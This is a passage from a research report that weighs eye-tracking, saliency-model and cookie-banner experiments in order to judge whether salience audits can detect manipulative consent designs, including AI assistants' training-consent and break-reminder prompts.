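This is better evidence about prominence than the null results for colour and size, because the experimenters added the highlight themselves and rotated the versions among participants. It shows that making part of a webpage conspicuous can draw people's eyes to it. But a yellow box with a red border stands out much more than a typical "Accept" button, so an ordinary difference in salience could have a far smaller effect.

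Das and colleagues also made people count aloud while they looked, either upwards in twos or backwards from 800 in sevens. People noticed the permanent box less often when the counting was harder, but the difference wasn't significant for the sudden box. A static design may therefore attract a busy person's eyes less than a relaxed person's, but a saliency map of a screenshot would be identical for both.

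A screenshot also leaves out the moment a pop-up appears. This matters if the auditor wants to know whether people notice the pop-up at all. It probably matters less when comparing two buttons, since both appear at the same time.

### How well the models do on interfaces

Both large gaze studies tested GBVS, which needs no training, alongside deep networks. They tested the networks before and after retraining them on gaze data from the same kinds of screen.

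| Study | Model | Retrained on these screens | AUC | Correlation with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leiva and colleagues | GBVS | No | 0.666 | 0.580 |
| Leiva and colleagues | SAM | No | 0.666 | 0.621 |
| Leiva and colleagues | SAM | Yes | 0.723 | 0.834 |
| Jiang and colleagues | GBVS | No | 0.756 | 0.314 |
| Jiang and colleagues | SAM | No | 0.822 | 0.522 |
| Jiang and colleagues | SAM | Yes | 0.885 | 0.720 |
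| Jiang and colleagues | UMSI | No | 0.778 | 0.431 |
| Jiang and colleagues | UMSI | Yes | 0.878 | 0.699 |

The figures can be compared only within each study, because the studies used different viewing times and equipment. Retraining improved results in both studies, most clearly on the correlation. The best model was a version of UMSI that Jiang and colleagues modified and retrained, with an AUC of 0.905.

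Jiang and colleagues' best model predicted gaze on desktop software less accurately when trained only on mobile screens (AUC 0.803) than when trained on all four interface types (0.890). None of the gaze datasets described here has a separate category for AI assistants, and we found no published eye-tracking study of an assistant's consent prompts. A model trained on existing interfaces might lose some accuracy on a chat window, but measuring the loss would require recording people's gaze on one.

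What does this imply for DeepRare? There appears to be no published test of DeepRare on interface screenshots, so the only evidence is indirect.

The results for GBVS give some reason to hope that DeepRare would predict gaze well on mobile screens. GBVS had the same AUC on those screens as a deep network trained on photographs, so a model can be competitive without training. DeepRare also did better than GBVS on everyday photographs, where its maps had a correlation of 0.59 with gaze, while Kong and colleagues list 0.43 for GBVS.

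The results for another untrained model, BMS, undermine this argument. Kong and colleagues report fairly close correlations for BMS and GBVS on a second collection of photographs, at 0.36 and 0.42. On Leiva and colleagues' mobile screens, GBVS reached 0.58, BMS only 0.13, and an early model by Itti and colleagues 0.08. So two untrained models that perform similarly on photographs can perform very differently on interfaces, and nobody knows which of them DeepRare would resemble.

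(The AUCs for BMS and the Itti model on mobile screens are stranger still, at 0.249 and 0.223. Taken literally, both models usually rated the places people looked at below the places they ignored, yet both maps correlate slightly positively with gaze. Leiva and colleagues don't explain this, so the correlations are the safer figures to rely on.)

A poor result on a whole screen wouldn't necessarily rule out DeepRare for comparing buttons. The retrained networks partly learned that people look towards the top left, which helps a lot across a page but perhaps very little between two buttons side by side, so an auditor needs a test on individual elements.

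In *A Deep Learning Framework for Visual Attention Prediction and Analysis*, Kenely, Seychell and colleagues (2025) made two versions of each of ten news pages, one with a distracting element and one designed to be less distracting. They compared how long people looked at the affected area with its rank in a system based on DeepGaze IIE, a deep network trained on photographs. In seven of the ten pairs, people spent less time looking at the area in the less distracting version, and the system also ranked it lower. In two pairs, viewing time and rank moved in opposite directions, and in one, people looked longer but the rank stayed the same.

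People looked less at the area in eight of the ten calmer versions, so always guessing "less" would have been right more often than the model, which was right in seven.

In an equivalent test for cookie banners, researchers would show people real banners, record which button each person fixates first, and count how often that button has the higher DeepRare score. With two buttons, random guessing would be right half the time. Repeating the test with the buttons swapped would separate the effect of salience from that of position.

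### Whose gaze, and whether a mouse will do

Most of the people in these datasets were young adults. The average age was about 26 in Leiva and colleagues' study, 27 in Jiang and colleagues' and 25 in Das and colleagues'. If older people look at screens differently, a model trained on such data will predict their gaze less accurately.

Kenely and colleagues tracked the eyes of 30 people. To look for age differences, they also used a cheaper method, asking 375 people aged 13 to 70 to view the news pages online and move or click the mouse on whatever interested them. They report significant differences between age groups on 5 of 20 interfaces, with older people drawn more to headlines and younger people to images.

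The five significant results for age are suggestive at best. The team ran 40 tests, one for horizontal and one for vertical position on each interface. Chance alone would produce about two significant results at the usual 5 percent level, and none of the five would survive a standard correction for running so many tests. Even in those five, age accounted for only 3 or 4 percent of the variation.

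The study's abstract gives mouse-tracking a score of 0.86 for how closely it approximates eye-tracking, on a stricter variant of AUC. According to the body of the paper, this figure comes from earlier work by other researchers, who used a collection of photographs and got 0.89 for eye-tracking itself. The figure therefore doesn't show that mouse-tracking can replace eye-tracking on an interface. In their own comparison, Kenely and colleagues found that mouse-tracking captured what stands out at first, while eye-tracking also recorded people settling down to read. They recommend supplementing eye-tracking with mouse-tracking, not replacing it.

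Jiang and colleagues are more sceptical, because moving a cursor is slower and more deliberate than moving the eyes. They point out that UMSI was trained on cursor data and improved greatly after retraining on gaze data. However, the retraining also used the same kinds of screens as the test, so some of the improvement may not come from the switch to gaze data.

Cursor maps have a more basic problem on consent prompts, because people move the mouse to the button they are about to press. A map of a banner would partly record people's choices, which an auditor needs to separate from what drew their attention.

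### Eye-tracking on cookie banners

In *My Eyes Don't Consent! Exploring Visual Attention in Cookie Consent Interfaces*, Inal, Volden and colleagues (2024) recorded people's gaze on three consent screens that represented good, suboptimal and bad design. No participants read the text. Most admitted to skipping the notice and not considering the options carefully.

Of the three designs, the bad one drew the most fixations and the longest total looking time. Inal and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people found it the hardest to decide on, rather than the most appealing.

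One visitor to a banner with a solid "Accept all" button and a faint link for refusing might click the button after two fixations. Another, who wants to refuse, might glance at the button, scan the paragraph, try the corner and return to the paragraph before finding the link. She might make fifteen fixations, most of them on parts of the screen that aren't eye-catching. A gaze map combining both visitors would be brightest where the second visitor searched.

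The usual tests of saliency models have the same weakness because they pool all the fixations from a viewing period, whatever their cause. The order of the fixations helps distinguish attraction from confusion. A button that people look at within the first moments probably attracted them, while looking back and forth between the same few places suggests they are searching. Das and colleagues measured the time to first fixation and found that people looked at the sudden highlight much sooner than the permanent one.

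The finding that nobody read the text also seems to conflict with the larger datasets, in which text attracted more fixations than anything else. People can fixate on a word without reading the notice, but the situations differ too. Participants in the larger studies had several seconds to look at a picture and nothing to decide, while someone facing a consent banner usually wants to get past it. A model trained on data from the larger studies may well overestimate how much attention people give to the explanation above the buttons.

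## Experiments on whether a more prominent button changes what people choose

Researchers use randomised experiments to test whether highlighting a button makes people more likely to press it, because eye-tracking can't show this. Most of these experiments concern cookie banners, and they give much stronger evidence that hidden options and pre-ticked boxes affect people's choices than that prominent buttons do.

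### A week of randomised banners

In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) ran the experiment closest to ordinary browsing. They recruited US adults through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research, and had them install a Chrome extension. Their analysis covers 563 people. In the survey phase, participants visited 20 websites the researchers had picked, from Facebook to obscure sites. They then browsed as usual for a week and saw about 22 more consent banners on average.

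Each time a participant reached a new website, the extension showed one of six banners at random. Each person therefore saw several designs, so the researchers could compare the same person's choices across sites. The baseline banner listed "Cookie Settings" first, then "Accept All", then "Reject All". The other five changed the order, hid an option behind the settings button, or greyed out the alternatives to "Accept". Every banner also had an X to close it.

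Participants' choices took effect on at least some sites. When a website had its own consent form, the extension showed the experimental banner instead and then clicked the matching option on the site's form. If a participant closed the banner, the extension did nothing and the site's default applied. But many US websites don't ask for consent, and the extension showed its banner on those too, where it presumably had nothing to click. The researchers told participants only that the extension would "try to pass on" their choices.

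### Hiding, reordering and greying out

The first row below shows the share of each choice on the baseline banner. The other rows show the change from the baseline in percentage points. An asterisk marks changes that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Banner | Accept: survey | Accept: browsing | Reject: survey | Reject: browsing | Close: survey | Close: browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
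| Baseline | 65% | 61% | 24% | 14% | 8% | 22% |
| "Reject" hidden, "Accept" first | +8.3* | +5.4* | −17.8* | −9.4* | +3.9* | +1.9 |
| "Accept" first, others grey | +3.5* | +3.1* | −1.7 | −1.6 | −1.2 | −2.0* |
| "Accept" first | +2.0 | +3.8* | −0.7 | −0.1 | −1.0 | −4.1* |
| "Reject" first | +0.3 | +0.4 | +1.4 | +2.0* | −1.2* | −2.3* |
| "Accept" hidden, "Reject" first | −46.4* | −42.7* | +19.3* | +8.6* | +23.3* | +30.2* |

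Hiding "Reject" eliminated about three-quarters of refusals in the survey phase and two-thirds in ordinary browsing. Participants could still reject everything by opening the settings and clicking once more, which took only about four extra seconds. Hiding "Accept" had a larger effect, since most people wanted to accept.

The banner that greyed out the alternatives raised acceptance by 3.5 points in the survey phase and 3.1 in browsing. But it also moved "Accept" to the top, and moving "Accept" without greying the alternatives raised acceptance by 2.0 and 3.8 points. Subtracting the second pair of figures from the first leaves +1.5 and −0.7 points for the greying itself. A regression in the paper's appendix that separates the design changes gives the same two figures, and neither differs significantly from zero. The 1.5 is evidently the basis for the statement in the paper's introduction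 that greying out the other options raises acceptance by less than 2 percent.

The experiment could plausibly have missed an effect of a point or so from greying, but an effect of five points would be hard to reconcile with the data. The standard errors are 1.0 points in the survey phase and 1.1 points in browsing, so the 95 percent confidence intervals run from about −0.5 to 3.5 points and from −2.9 to 1.5 points, respectively. Lin (2026) calls the impact "null-to-small" in *Designing Consent*, a newer version of the paper.

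The order of the buttons had a clearer effect in ordinary browsing. Placing "Accept" first raised acceptance by 3.8 points and lowered the share of people who closed the banner by 4.1 points, while the share who rejected hardly changed. The extra acceptances therefore seem to have come from people who would otherwise have closed the banner, rather than from people who wanted to refuse.

Greying the "Reject" button may have led a few people to close the banner instead of refusing. In the appendix's results for browsing, greying is associated with a 2.1-point increase in closing, which is significant, and a 1.4-point decrease in rejecting, which is not quite significant.

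### What closing the banner means

People closed the baseline banner 22 percent of the time in ordinary browsing, compared with 8 percent in the survey phase, and they closed banners more often as the week went on. When asked afterwards what closing the banner did, 52.2 percent said it rejected cookies and 21.7 percent said it accepted them. US websites usually collect cookies unless the visitor objects, so most people were mistaken. These percentages appear to be shares of all participants, including the 14 percent or so who never answered. Among those who did answer, about 60 percent would have held the mistaken belief.

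Farronato and colleagues used these beliefs to estimate what people intended when they closed a banner. They estimated that people meant about 30 percent of their choices in each phase as refusals, but the average participant explicitly rejected cookies only 16 percent of the time. Many people who thought they had refused would therefore have been tracked on a typical US site.

Comparing the salience of "Accept" and "Reject" would reveal none of this. An auditor would also have to find out what pressing the X does, which may require reading the site's code or watching which cookies it sets.

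### One experiment, cited both ways

An older and larger field experiment seems at first to contradict these results. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) varied the cookie notices on a German e-commerce site and recorded the responses of 82,890 visitors over three experiments. Later researchers disagree about what it showed: *Cookiescanner* (2023), which describes a tool for evaluating consent notices, cites it as evidence that highlighted buttons are effective, while Farronato and colleagues cite it as evidence that differences in salience have a minimal effect.

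The original figures explain the disagreement. The second of the three experiments, with about 36,000 visitors, tested three kinds of nudge:

- **A highlighted "Accept" with no way to decline.** On mobile devices, 50.8 percent of visitors clicked a highlighted button and 39.2 percent clicked a plain text link. On desktop computers, the figures were 26.9 and 21.1 percent.
- **A highlighted "Accept" beside a plain "Decline".** Compared with two matching buttons, acceptance differed by 3.6 points on mobile devices and 0.8 points on desktop computers.
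- **Boxes already ticked.** About 30 percent of mobile visitors and 10 percent of desktop visitors accepted everything. When the boxes started out empty, fewer than 0.1 percent did.

Utz and colleagues group all three under "nudging" and report a strong overall association with people's choices (a Cramér's V of 0.50, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Most of that association must come from the ticked boxes. In the two-button comparison, which is the one that resembles a salience audit, highlighting had an effect of at most a few points. The experiment therefore supports the claim that nudges work, but gives little evidence that highlighting one of two buttons does.

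Among the shop's visitors who submitted a consent form, 83.55 percent left every box ticked when the boxes started out ticked, and 0.16 percent ticked every box when they started out empty. Utz and colleagues found a similar pattern for defaults in three million records from Cookiebot, which supplies consent banners to websites. The equivalent figures there were 98.84 and 5.59 percent.

Prominence did affect whether visitors answered the notice at all. In the first experiment, 37.1 percent of visitors responded to a notice in the bottom-left corner, but only 2.9 percent responded to a thin bar across the top. This may be partly because the corner notice covered text people wanted to read. Still, the result fits the larger effect of highlighting a lone "Accept" button, and the week-long US experiment, where reordering mostly got answers from people who would otherwise have closed the banner.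 Prominence may get more people to respond but have much less influence on which of two visible answers they choose, which would explain all three results.

The German site had unusually hurried visitors, about 85 percent of whom left within ten seconds. People who stay longer might respond differently.

### Does habit hide the effect?

An experiment on British participants illustrates why Grossman and colleagues distrusted acceptance rates from people who may click "Accept" out of habit.

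In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021) asked 228 people for their first impressions of eight invented news websites. The aim was actually to see how they answered each site's consent request. The requests covered every combination of three design changes: "Agree" already selected, "Agree" coloured blue, and "Do Not Agree" hidden behind "Manage options". Participants agreed 93.8 percent of the time, and only 4 percent ever varied their answer.

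None of the three changes had a detectable effect, but acceptance was so high that the experiment had little chance of finding one. The estimates for the blue button are compatible with anything from a quarter of the original odds of agreeing to seven times those odds.

The team then repeated the experiment with 255 new people and reversed every nudge to favour refusal. Agreement fell to 53.2 percent, and 36.1 percent of participants varied their answers. Preselecting "Do Not Agree" doubled the odds of refusing, and hiding "Agree" multiplied them by about two and a half. Colouring "Do Not Agree" blue had no measurable effect. The upper end of the 95 percent interval was an increase of about 23 percent in the odds of refusing.

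The second experiment is evidence against the idea that habit alone hides the effect of colour. If habit had hidden the effects of all three nudges in the first experiment, reversing the nudges should have revealed all three effects, but it revealed only two. The experiment is also evidence against the idea that people have learned to press whichever button is coloured, because the blue "Do Not Agree" button should then have attracted many clicks.

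One reason for caution is that each combination of nudges appeared on only one of the eight websites, so differences between the sites could have affected the results. Another is that the options were radio buttons followed by a "Continue" button, which is rare on real banners. Graßl and colleagues had to use this design because an ordinary button can't be preselected.

The US experiment is a second check on the role of habit, because Americans see fewer consent banners than Europeans. Its participants accepted 61 to 65 percent of the time on the baseline banner, far below the British 94 percent, and they often varied their answers. Greying out the alternatives still made little difference. The researchers also found no difference in choices between people shown banners at most once every 10 minutes and people shown them at most once every 60 minutes, but a week may be too short to form a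 habit.

### When a button becomes a link

Changing the "decline" option from a button to a link, a purely visual change, does seem to have a strong effect on what people choose. *Cookie Disclaimers* (Berens, Dietmann and colleagues, 2022) examined how a banner's design and people's attitudes affect their choices. According to the summary in *Cookiescanner*, it too found no effect from coloured highlighting, but a strong one from changing the button to a link. The German shop's visitors also responded differently to a highlighted button and a text link.

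One possible reason a link matters more than a colour is that people may not recognise a link inside or below a paragraph as an answer to the question, which leaves them in much the same position as if the option were hidden. A pale button still looks like a button, so someone who wants to refuse can find it. If this explanation is right, the effect has as much to do with obstruction as with salience.

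A salience score would probably register link styling, but it might understate its importance. In the regression by Grossman and colleagues, link styling changed a button's score less than a one-standard-deviation change in contrast did. In the behavioural evidence, link styling affects people's choices more than contrast does.

Some studies make prominence look more powerful than it is because they use the word "prominence" to describe obstruction. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) report under the heading "Button prominence" that consent rose by 22 to 23 points in an experiment with 40 participants. But they had removed the "Reject all" button from the first page, not just made it fainter. In *Accepting cookies*, Papenmeier, Halama and Reichert (2025) varied both highlighting and the effort needed to refuse, and they report a strong influence of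 "external choice factors", a term that covers both. Habib and colleagues (2022) found a sizeable difference between two banners, according to Farronato and colleagues, but one banner hid the reject option and the other made rejection the default.

### Trust, small effects and unfamiliar prompts

Grossman and colleagues also raised the concern that participants trust researchers with their data. The US volunteers had agreed to install software that recorded their browsing, which probably put off the most private people. In *Farronato, Fradkin and Lin "Designing Consent"*, a discussion presented at the US Federal Trade Commission, Jin (2026) asks whether 61 to 65 percent acceptance is too high given the privacy concerns people express in surveys, and whether people accept because they fear that a site will stop working properly. Of those who accepted all cookies, 17.6 percent gave the functioning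 of the website as their reason. According to Farronato and colleagues, an experiment by Bielova and colleagues (2024) found even higher acceptance, 83 percent, without any nudge.

These concerns apply mainly to the overall level of acceptance. Trust in the researchers would raise acceptance on both the grey and the coloured banners, so the difference between them could still be accurate. That difference would be misleading if people who didn't sign up respond more to colour than those who did, or if acceptance was already too high for any design to raise it. The second problem affects the first British experiment but not the American one, where more than a third of the choices on the baseline banner were something other than "Accept".

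A different objection is that a small effect can still matter. If highlighting raised acceptance by 1.5 points, a company that asked 100 million people would gain 1.5 million acceptances. Academic experiments are poorly suited to detecting effects of this size. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference d between two versions at the usual significance level, a researcher needs roughly

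n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

people per version, where p is the share who accept. With p at 0.6 and d at 0.01, that is 38,400 people per version. The US experiment recorded about 2,100 choices per banner in ordinary browsing, although comparing each participant with themselves made those choices more informative. A large company can easily test a prompt on enough users to find a one-point effect, and might reasonably keep a highlighted button for that reason, even though the published experiments can't distinguish its effect from zero.

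It is unclear whether these results apply to AI assistants, because all of the experiments used cookie banners. A prompt about training on someone's conversations is less familiar and may seem more serious. People with no routine for such a prompt might read it carefully and pay little attention to the colours, but those who don't understand the question might take the brighter button as a recommendation. Americans accepted relatively rarely, and greying had only a weak effect on them. This suggests that unfamiliarity alone doesn't make highlighting powerful, though these participants had still seen cookie banners before. The follow-up survey that Lin describes found consistent privacy attitudes in US and European samples, but it didn't test whether the same buttons have the same effects in both places or on a different kind of prompt.

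### What a salience flag predicts

An audit might flag a consent prompt because the salience score for "Accept" is 20 percent higher than the score for "Reject". If both options are recognisable buttons on the same screen, the cookie experiments suggest that the highlighting adds between zero and about four acceptances per 100 people who see the prompt. The effect could be considerably larger if "Reject" is a link.

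Knowing the size of the salience gap doesn't narrow this range, because none of these experiments reports salience scores for its banners. Nobody knows whether a gap of 40 percent affects more people than a gap of 10 percent. Researchers could begin to find out by scoring banners that have already been tested, starting with the two US banners that both put "Accept" first and differ only in colour. Any difference in their scores could be compared directly with the difference in choices.

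The existing method is particularly weak at assessing button order. In the week of ordinary browsing, placing "Accept" first was the only purely visual change that clearly raised acceptance. The cookie-banner audit averages over flipped screenshots, so its scores barely change with button order. They change a lot with contrast, although the evidence that contrast affects people's choices is weak.

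The 38 percent of banners that the audit flagged all offered "Reject" without an extra click. In ordinary browsing, moving "Reject" one click away eliminated about 9 of every 14 refusals, while greying it out eliminated one or two at most. Prompts that hide "Reject" should therefore come first in a ranking by likely effect on people's choices, even if their visible buttons match perfectly.

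## Scoring the pop-ups and settings of AI assistants

Companies have published pictures of some of the prompts in their AI assistants, and researchers and journalists have described others. The salience scores below come from assumed values, not measurements.

### Three documented screens

On 28 August 2025 Anthropic began using a pop-up to ask people with Free, Pro and Max accounts for its assistant Claude to accept new terms that covered training future models on their conversations. Wheeler (2025) describes the change in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, which tracks companies' terms. Anthropic had previously trained on conversations only if the user turned a setting on, but under the new terms it would do so unless the user turned the setting off.

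According to the news site techyes, Anthropic's pop-up had a heading in large letters, "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies", and a big black "Accept" button. The request to use chats and coding sessions for training was in a few lines of smaller print, beside a switch that was already on. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* also mentions a faint "Not now" button, and argues that the design encourages people to accept without thinking.

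Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) includes a picture of the screen and presents the switch as a choice that users can change at any time in their privacy settings. Anthropic keeps new and resumed conversations for five years if the switch is on and 30 days if it is off.

The deadline seems to have moved. The pop-up gave 28 September 2025 as the date the terms would take effect, but Anthropic's announcement, still dated August, now gives users until 8 October. The Decoder says that anyone who didn't opt out by the deadline would be allowing training. According to Anthropic, not responding didn't count as permission, and after the deadline people had to choose a setting before they could keep using Claude.

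ChatGPT shows a reminder to take a break when someone has been chatting for a long time. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) report that its "Keep chatting" option is a large black button, while "This was helpful" is small text with no button around it. They treat the second option as the exit and criticise it as faint and vague. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative 'Dark Patterns' of AI Chatbots* adds that the reminder has no option for someone who found it unhelpful or wants to stop for another reason.

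OpenAI showed the reminder in an August 2025 post, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. The company says there that its goal isn't to hold people's attention, and that it cares less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they come back daily, weekly or monthly.

The third case is Meta AI's "share" button. Joshi and colleagues report that many people who pressed it, perhaps meaning to show a conversation to a friend or two, didn't realise that anyone could then find the conversation. Other assistants have had similar problems. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI let search engines index shared chats until a public backlash, and that Amazon lets them index chats from its assistant Nova after removing the user's name.

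A salience score is of little use for the share button, because there is no competing option and the problem is what happens after the click. An auditor could test that directly by sharing a conversation from one account and looking for it from another. If there is a warning next to the button, the score might still help in judging whether people would notice it.

### What happens if users change nothing

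Most of the large assistants have the setting shown in Claude's pop-up, but usually don't present it in a pop-up. King and colleagues at Stanford read 28 policies and help pages from six US developers. Most of the documents date from May 2025, but the team took account of Anthropic's change that August.

| Developer and assistant | Trains on chats by default | Offers an opt-out | Keeps chats indefinitely |
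|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nova) | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Yes | Not specified | Yes |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The review's text is less clear-cut than its table. It counts all six companies as training on chats by default. Amazon's written policies don't mention AI training, so the team relied on a notice in the Nova interface saying that Amazon may keep and review conversations to improve its services, including AI models. The text says that Google gives no clear way to opt out, but the table lists an opt-out. Every developer appears to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations, so a "No" in the last column describes the usual rule, with exceptions.

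Joshi and colleagues still cited training by default as a prominent example in May 2026. They also say Meta AI doesn't let people opt out, which would fill one of the gaps in the table. Companies revise these policies often, so an auditor would have to check each setting on the day of the audit.

Business customers usually get the opposite default. OpenAI, for example, doesn't train on an organisation's data unless the organisation opts in. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), a summary of the review, recommends making training opt-in for everyone.

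In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) gave ten computer science students a simulated version of ChatGPT and tasks such as summarising emails and searching a lease. The students didn't know the study was about privacy. They could turn off training in the settings, under the profile icon, as in the real interface at the time. In the first session, nobody looked for the setting.

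In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send a message containing details such as a phone number. The panel included a shortcut to the training setting, and four of the ten students opted out of training. A fifth said she would opt out, but left training on after reading the setting's description, which matched ChatGPT's own.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of making the switch visible, because every student had the panel only in the second session, and the panel also warned them about the sensitive details in their messages. The first session still shows that a saliency model could give the switch an excellent score on a settings page that none of these ten people looked for. The fifth student's change of mind points to another limitation of saliency maps, which don't account for what the description says.

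### A procedure for assistants

An audit of an assistant would need more steps than an audit of a cookie banner, mostly because its controls are more varied. One workable order is:

1. Capture every state of the screen, on phones and computers and in light and dark themes.
2. Outline each control, including switches and links.
3. Use each control on a test account and record what it does to the user's data.
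4. Compare the scores of options that have opposite outcomes.
5. Repeat the scoring on slightly altered copies of each image.
6. Record people's gaze on a sample of the screens, and check whether they look first at the control with the higher score.

**Screen states.** A switch that is brightly coloured when on and grey when off would have two different scores. On a small phone, a control may lie below the edge of the screen and have no score until the user scrolls. Light and dark themes also need separate scores, since Grossman and colleagues attribute the slightly higher scores of darker buttons to the white space that fills most landing pages.

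When one option is plain text, the result can depend on where the auditor draws its outline. Suppose the pixels in a solid button average 140 on the saliency map and those in a tight box around the text option average 120, a salience gap of 17 percent. The clickable area may be twice as large as the tight box. If the extra half averages 20, the whole area averages 70 and the gap becomes 100 percent. Neither outline is wrong, so the auditor should pick a rule before seeing any scores and also report the result under the other rule.

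**Effects on data.** Labels are an unreliable guide to what a control does. Joshi and colleagues mention a researcher who turned off ChatGPT's "data consent" option and lost two years of work because the system deleted the chat history, so it is safer to test controls on a disposable account. Some effects never appear on the screen, such as whether a conversation is kept for 30 days or five years, so the auditor also has to read the policy and save a dated copy. Anthropic's announcement, for example, now gives a different deadline from the one in the pop-up.

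For assistants, it would be better to make altered copies with the cookie-banner audit's small shifts and colour changes, but without its random flips, which hide the effect of a button's position. It would also be better to score one copy with the options swapped. If the gap between their scores changes, position contributes to it.

**Gaze.** The sample should include both phones and chat windows, since DeepRare is untested on either.

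### The break reminder

The break reminder looks like an easy case because, like a cookie banner, it has two rival options on one small screen. The regression from the banner audit, in which link styling cost 0.074 and each standard deviation of contrast was worth 0.105, gives a rough idea of the difference in salience that an auditor might find. If "This was helpful" counts as a link, and its contrast with the pop-up is two standard deviations lower than that of "Keep chatting", the predicted difference is

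−0.074 − (2 × 0.105) = −0.284

or about 0.28 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. This is an illustration with an assumed contrast, and nobody has measured the real pop-up.

The assumption of two standard deviations is reasonable. Grossman and colleagues measured contrast as the difference between the average brightness of a button and that of its banner, on a scale from 0 to 255. If the pop-up is white (255), the black button with its white lettering averages 30, and the box around the plain text averages 225, then the contrasts are 225 and 30, a difference of 195. Values between 0 and 255 can't have a standard deviation above 127.5, so a difference of 195 is at least 1.5 standard deviations and probably more.

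To turn 0.28 into a salience gap, the auditor would also need the score of one of the options. If "Keep chatting" scored 0.80, the text would score 0.52 and the gap would be 54 percent. If "Keep chatting" scored 0.50, the gap would be 127 percent. Both gaps are far above the 7 percent threshold, so the prompt would be flagged either way. The auditor would need the exact gap to rank prompts by its size.

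The reminder becomes harder to assess at the third step, when the auditor presses the buttons. "Keep chatting" returns the user to the conversation. But the label "This was helpful" doesn't indicate that the button ends the chat, and if it only closes the reminder, both buttons return the user to the conversation. The user would then have to close the app to stop chatting, and the pop-up has no button for that. Unlike a choice on a cookie banner, pressing "Keep chatting" also doesn't bind the user, who can freely leave ten seconds later.

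It is also less clear what the company wants. OpenAI earns money from people who use ChatGPT, so it has a reason to keep them there, but it also chose to interrupt them with a suggestion to stop. A designer might have emphasised "Keep chatting" to hold on to users, or because most people who see an unexpected pop-up want to get back to what they were doing.

An experiment could show whether the emphasis matters. OpenAI could randomly show people the existing reminder, a version with two matching buttons, or one that emphasises a button labelled "Take a break". It should compare how soon people stop chatting rather than which button they press, because someone who presses "Take a break" may keep chatting. A fourth group with no reminder would show whether the pop-up has any effect.

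### The terms pop-up

An auditor who applied the cookie-banner method to Claude's pop-up would outline "Accept" and "Not now", find a large gap between their salience scores, and report that the screen steers people towards sharing their data. That conclusion might be true, but the comparison wouldn't support it, because the switch, not the "Accept" button, controls whether Anthropic trains on the user's conversations.

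| What the user does | New terms | Training on new chats | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses "Accept" with the switch on | Accepted | Allowed | Five years |
| Turns the switch off, then presses "Accept" | Accepted | Not allowed | 30 days |
| Presses "Not now" | Postponed | Not yet allowed | 30 days for now |

(The last row is an inference from the button's label and from Anthropic's statement that the terms took effect when a user accepted them.)

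People press the same black "Accept" button whether they allow training or refuse it, so the gap in salience scores between "Accept" and "Not now" measures how strongly the screen emphasises deciding now over deciding later.

If Anthropic had made "Not now" as large and black as "Accept", the gap between the buttons would have disappeared, and the pop-up would have passed an audit limited to them. But the main problem would have remained, because anyone who pressed "Accept" without touching the switch would still have allowed training and five years of storage.

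The switch has no rival button, but the auditor could outline it together with its label and compare their salience score with that of "Accept". A much lower score for the switch would support The Decoder's complaint that it is easy to miss. This comparison has no natural threshold, though, because people don't expect a setting to stand out as much as the button that submits it.

A better comparison would be a mock-up that replaces the switch with two matching buttons, "Allow training" and "Don't allow training", and leaves everything else the same. Researchers could show each version to a random half of a group, then ask people what they had agreed to. If many more people with the original version had allowed training without knowing it, the design would have caused measurable harm.

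The cookie experiments suggest that the switch's default position would matter more than the colours, since pre-ticked boxes affected visitors to the German shopping site far more than a highlighted button did. The size of the effect could be quite different for a question about training on private conversations, but it would be surprising if the default had no effect.

Anthropic's design has some merit. It showed the switch to every existing user on the affected plans, whereas OpenAI, according to The Decoder, had training on from the start and left users to find the setting. None of the students in Hadi Nezhad and colleagues' study looked for that setting on their own. Joshi and colleagues recommend that companies announce changes in simple language and give users time to adjust, and Anthropic's pop-up gave them 41 days, counting to the later deadline. They also recommend that training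 be off until the user turns it on, which Anthropic did not do. Opt-out rates would show whether Claude's visible switch or ChatGPT's hidden one leaves more people sharing data unintentionally, but the companies hold those figures.

### Problems nobody has tested

#### Sparse screens

A chat window is often almost blank, and DeepRare scores features by how rare they are. That could inflate the score of anything displayed in the window, and it might inflate the score of faint text the most.

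Take one of the feature maps inside the model. It responds strongly to a black button that covers 1 percent of the screen, moderately to some grey text that covers 0.25 percent, and not at all to the blank remainder. The formula from the cookie-banner audit, with logarithms to base 2, gives

button: −log(0.01) = 6.64 bits

text: −log(0.0025) = 8.64 bits

The grey text gets the higher value because the formula depends on how many pixels share a level of response, not on how strong the response is. On a busier page, photographs and paragraphs might also produce moderate responses. If such responses covered 20 percent of the page, the grey text's value would fall to 2.32 bits, well below the button's.

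On a sparse screen, the model could therefore understate how much a black button dominates a faint alternative, and in an extreme case it could score the faint one higher. This may never happen in practice, because the full model combines thousands of such maps, many of which will favour the button. Contrast also raised the scores of landing pages in the banner audit, even though those pages had plenty of white space. An auditor could check quickly by scoring a few invented chat screens where it is obvious which option stands out more.

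#### What lies behind the pop-up

The same pop-up can appear over an empty window, a long conversation or a picture the user has just generated. Differences between websites accounted for about half of the variation in the banner scores, which suggests that surroundings strongly affect the scores.

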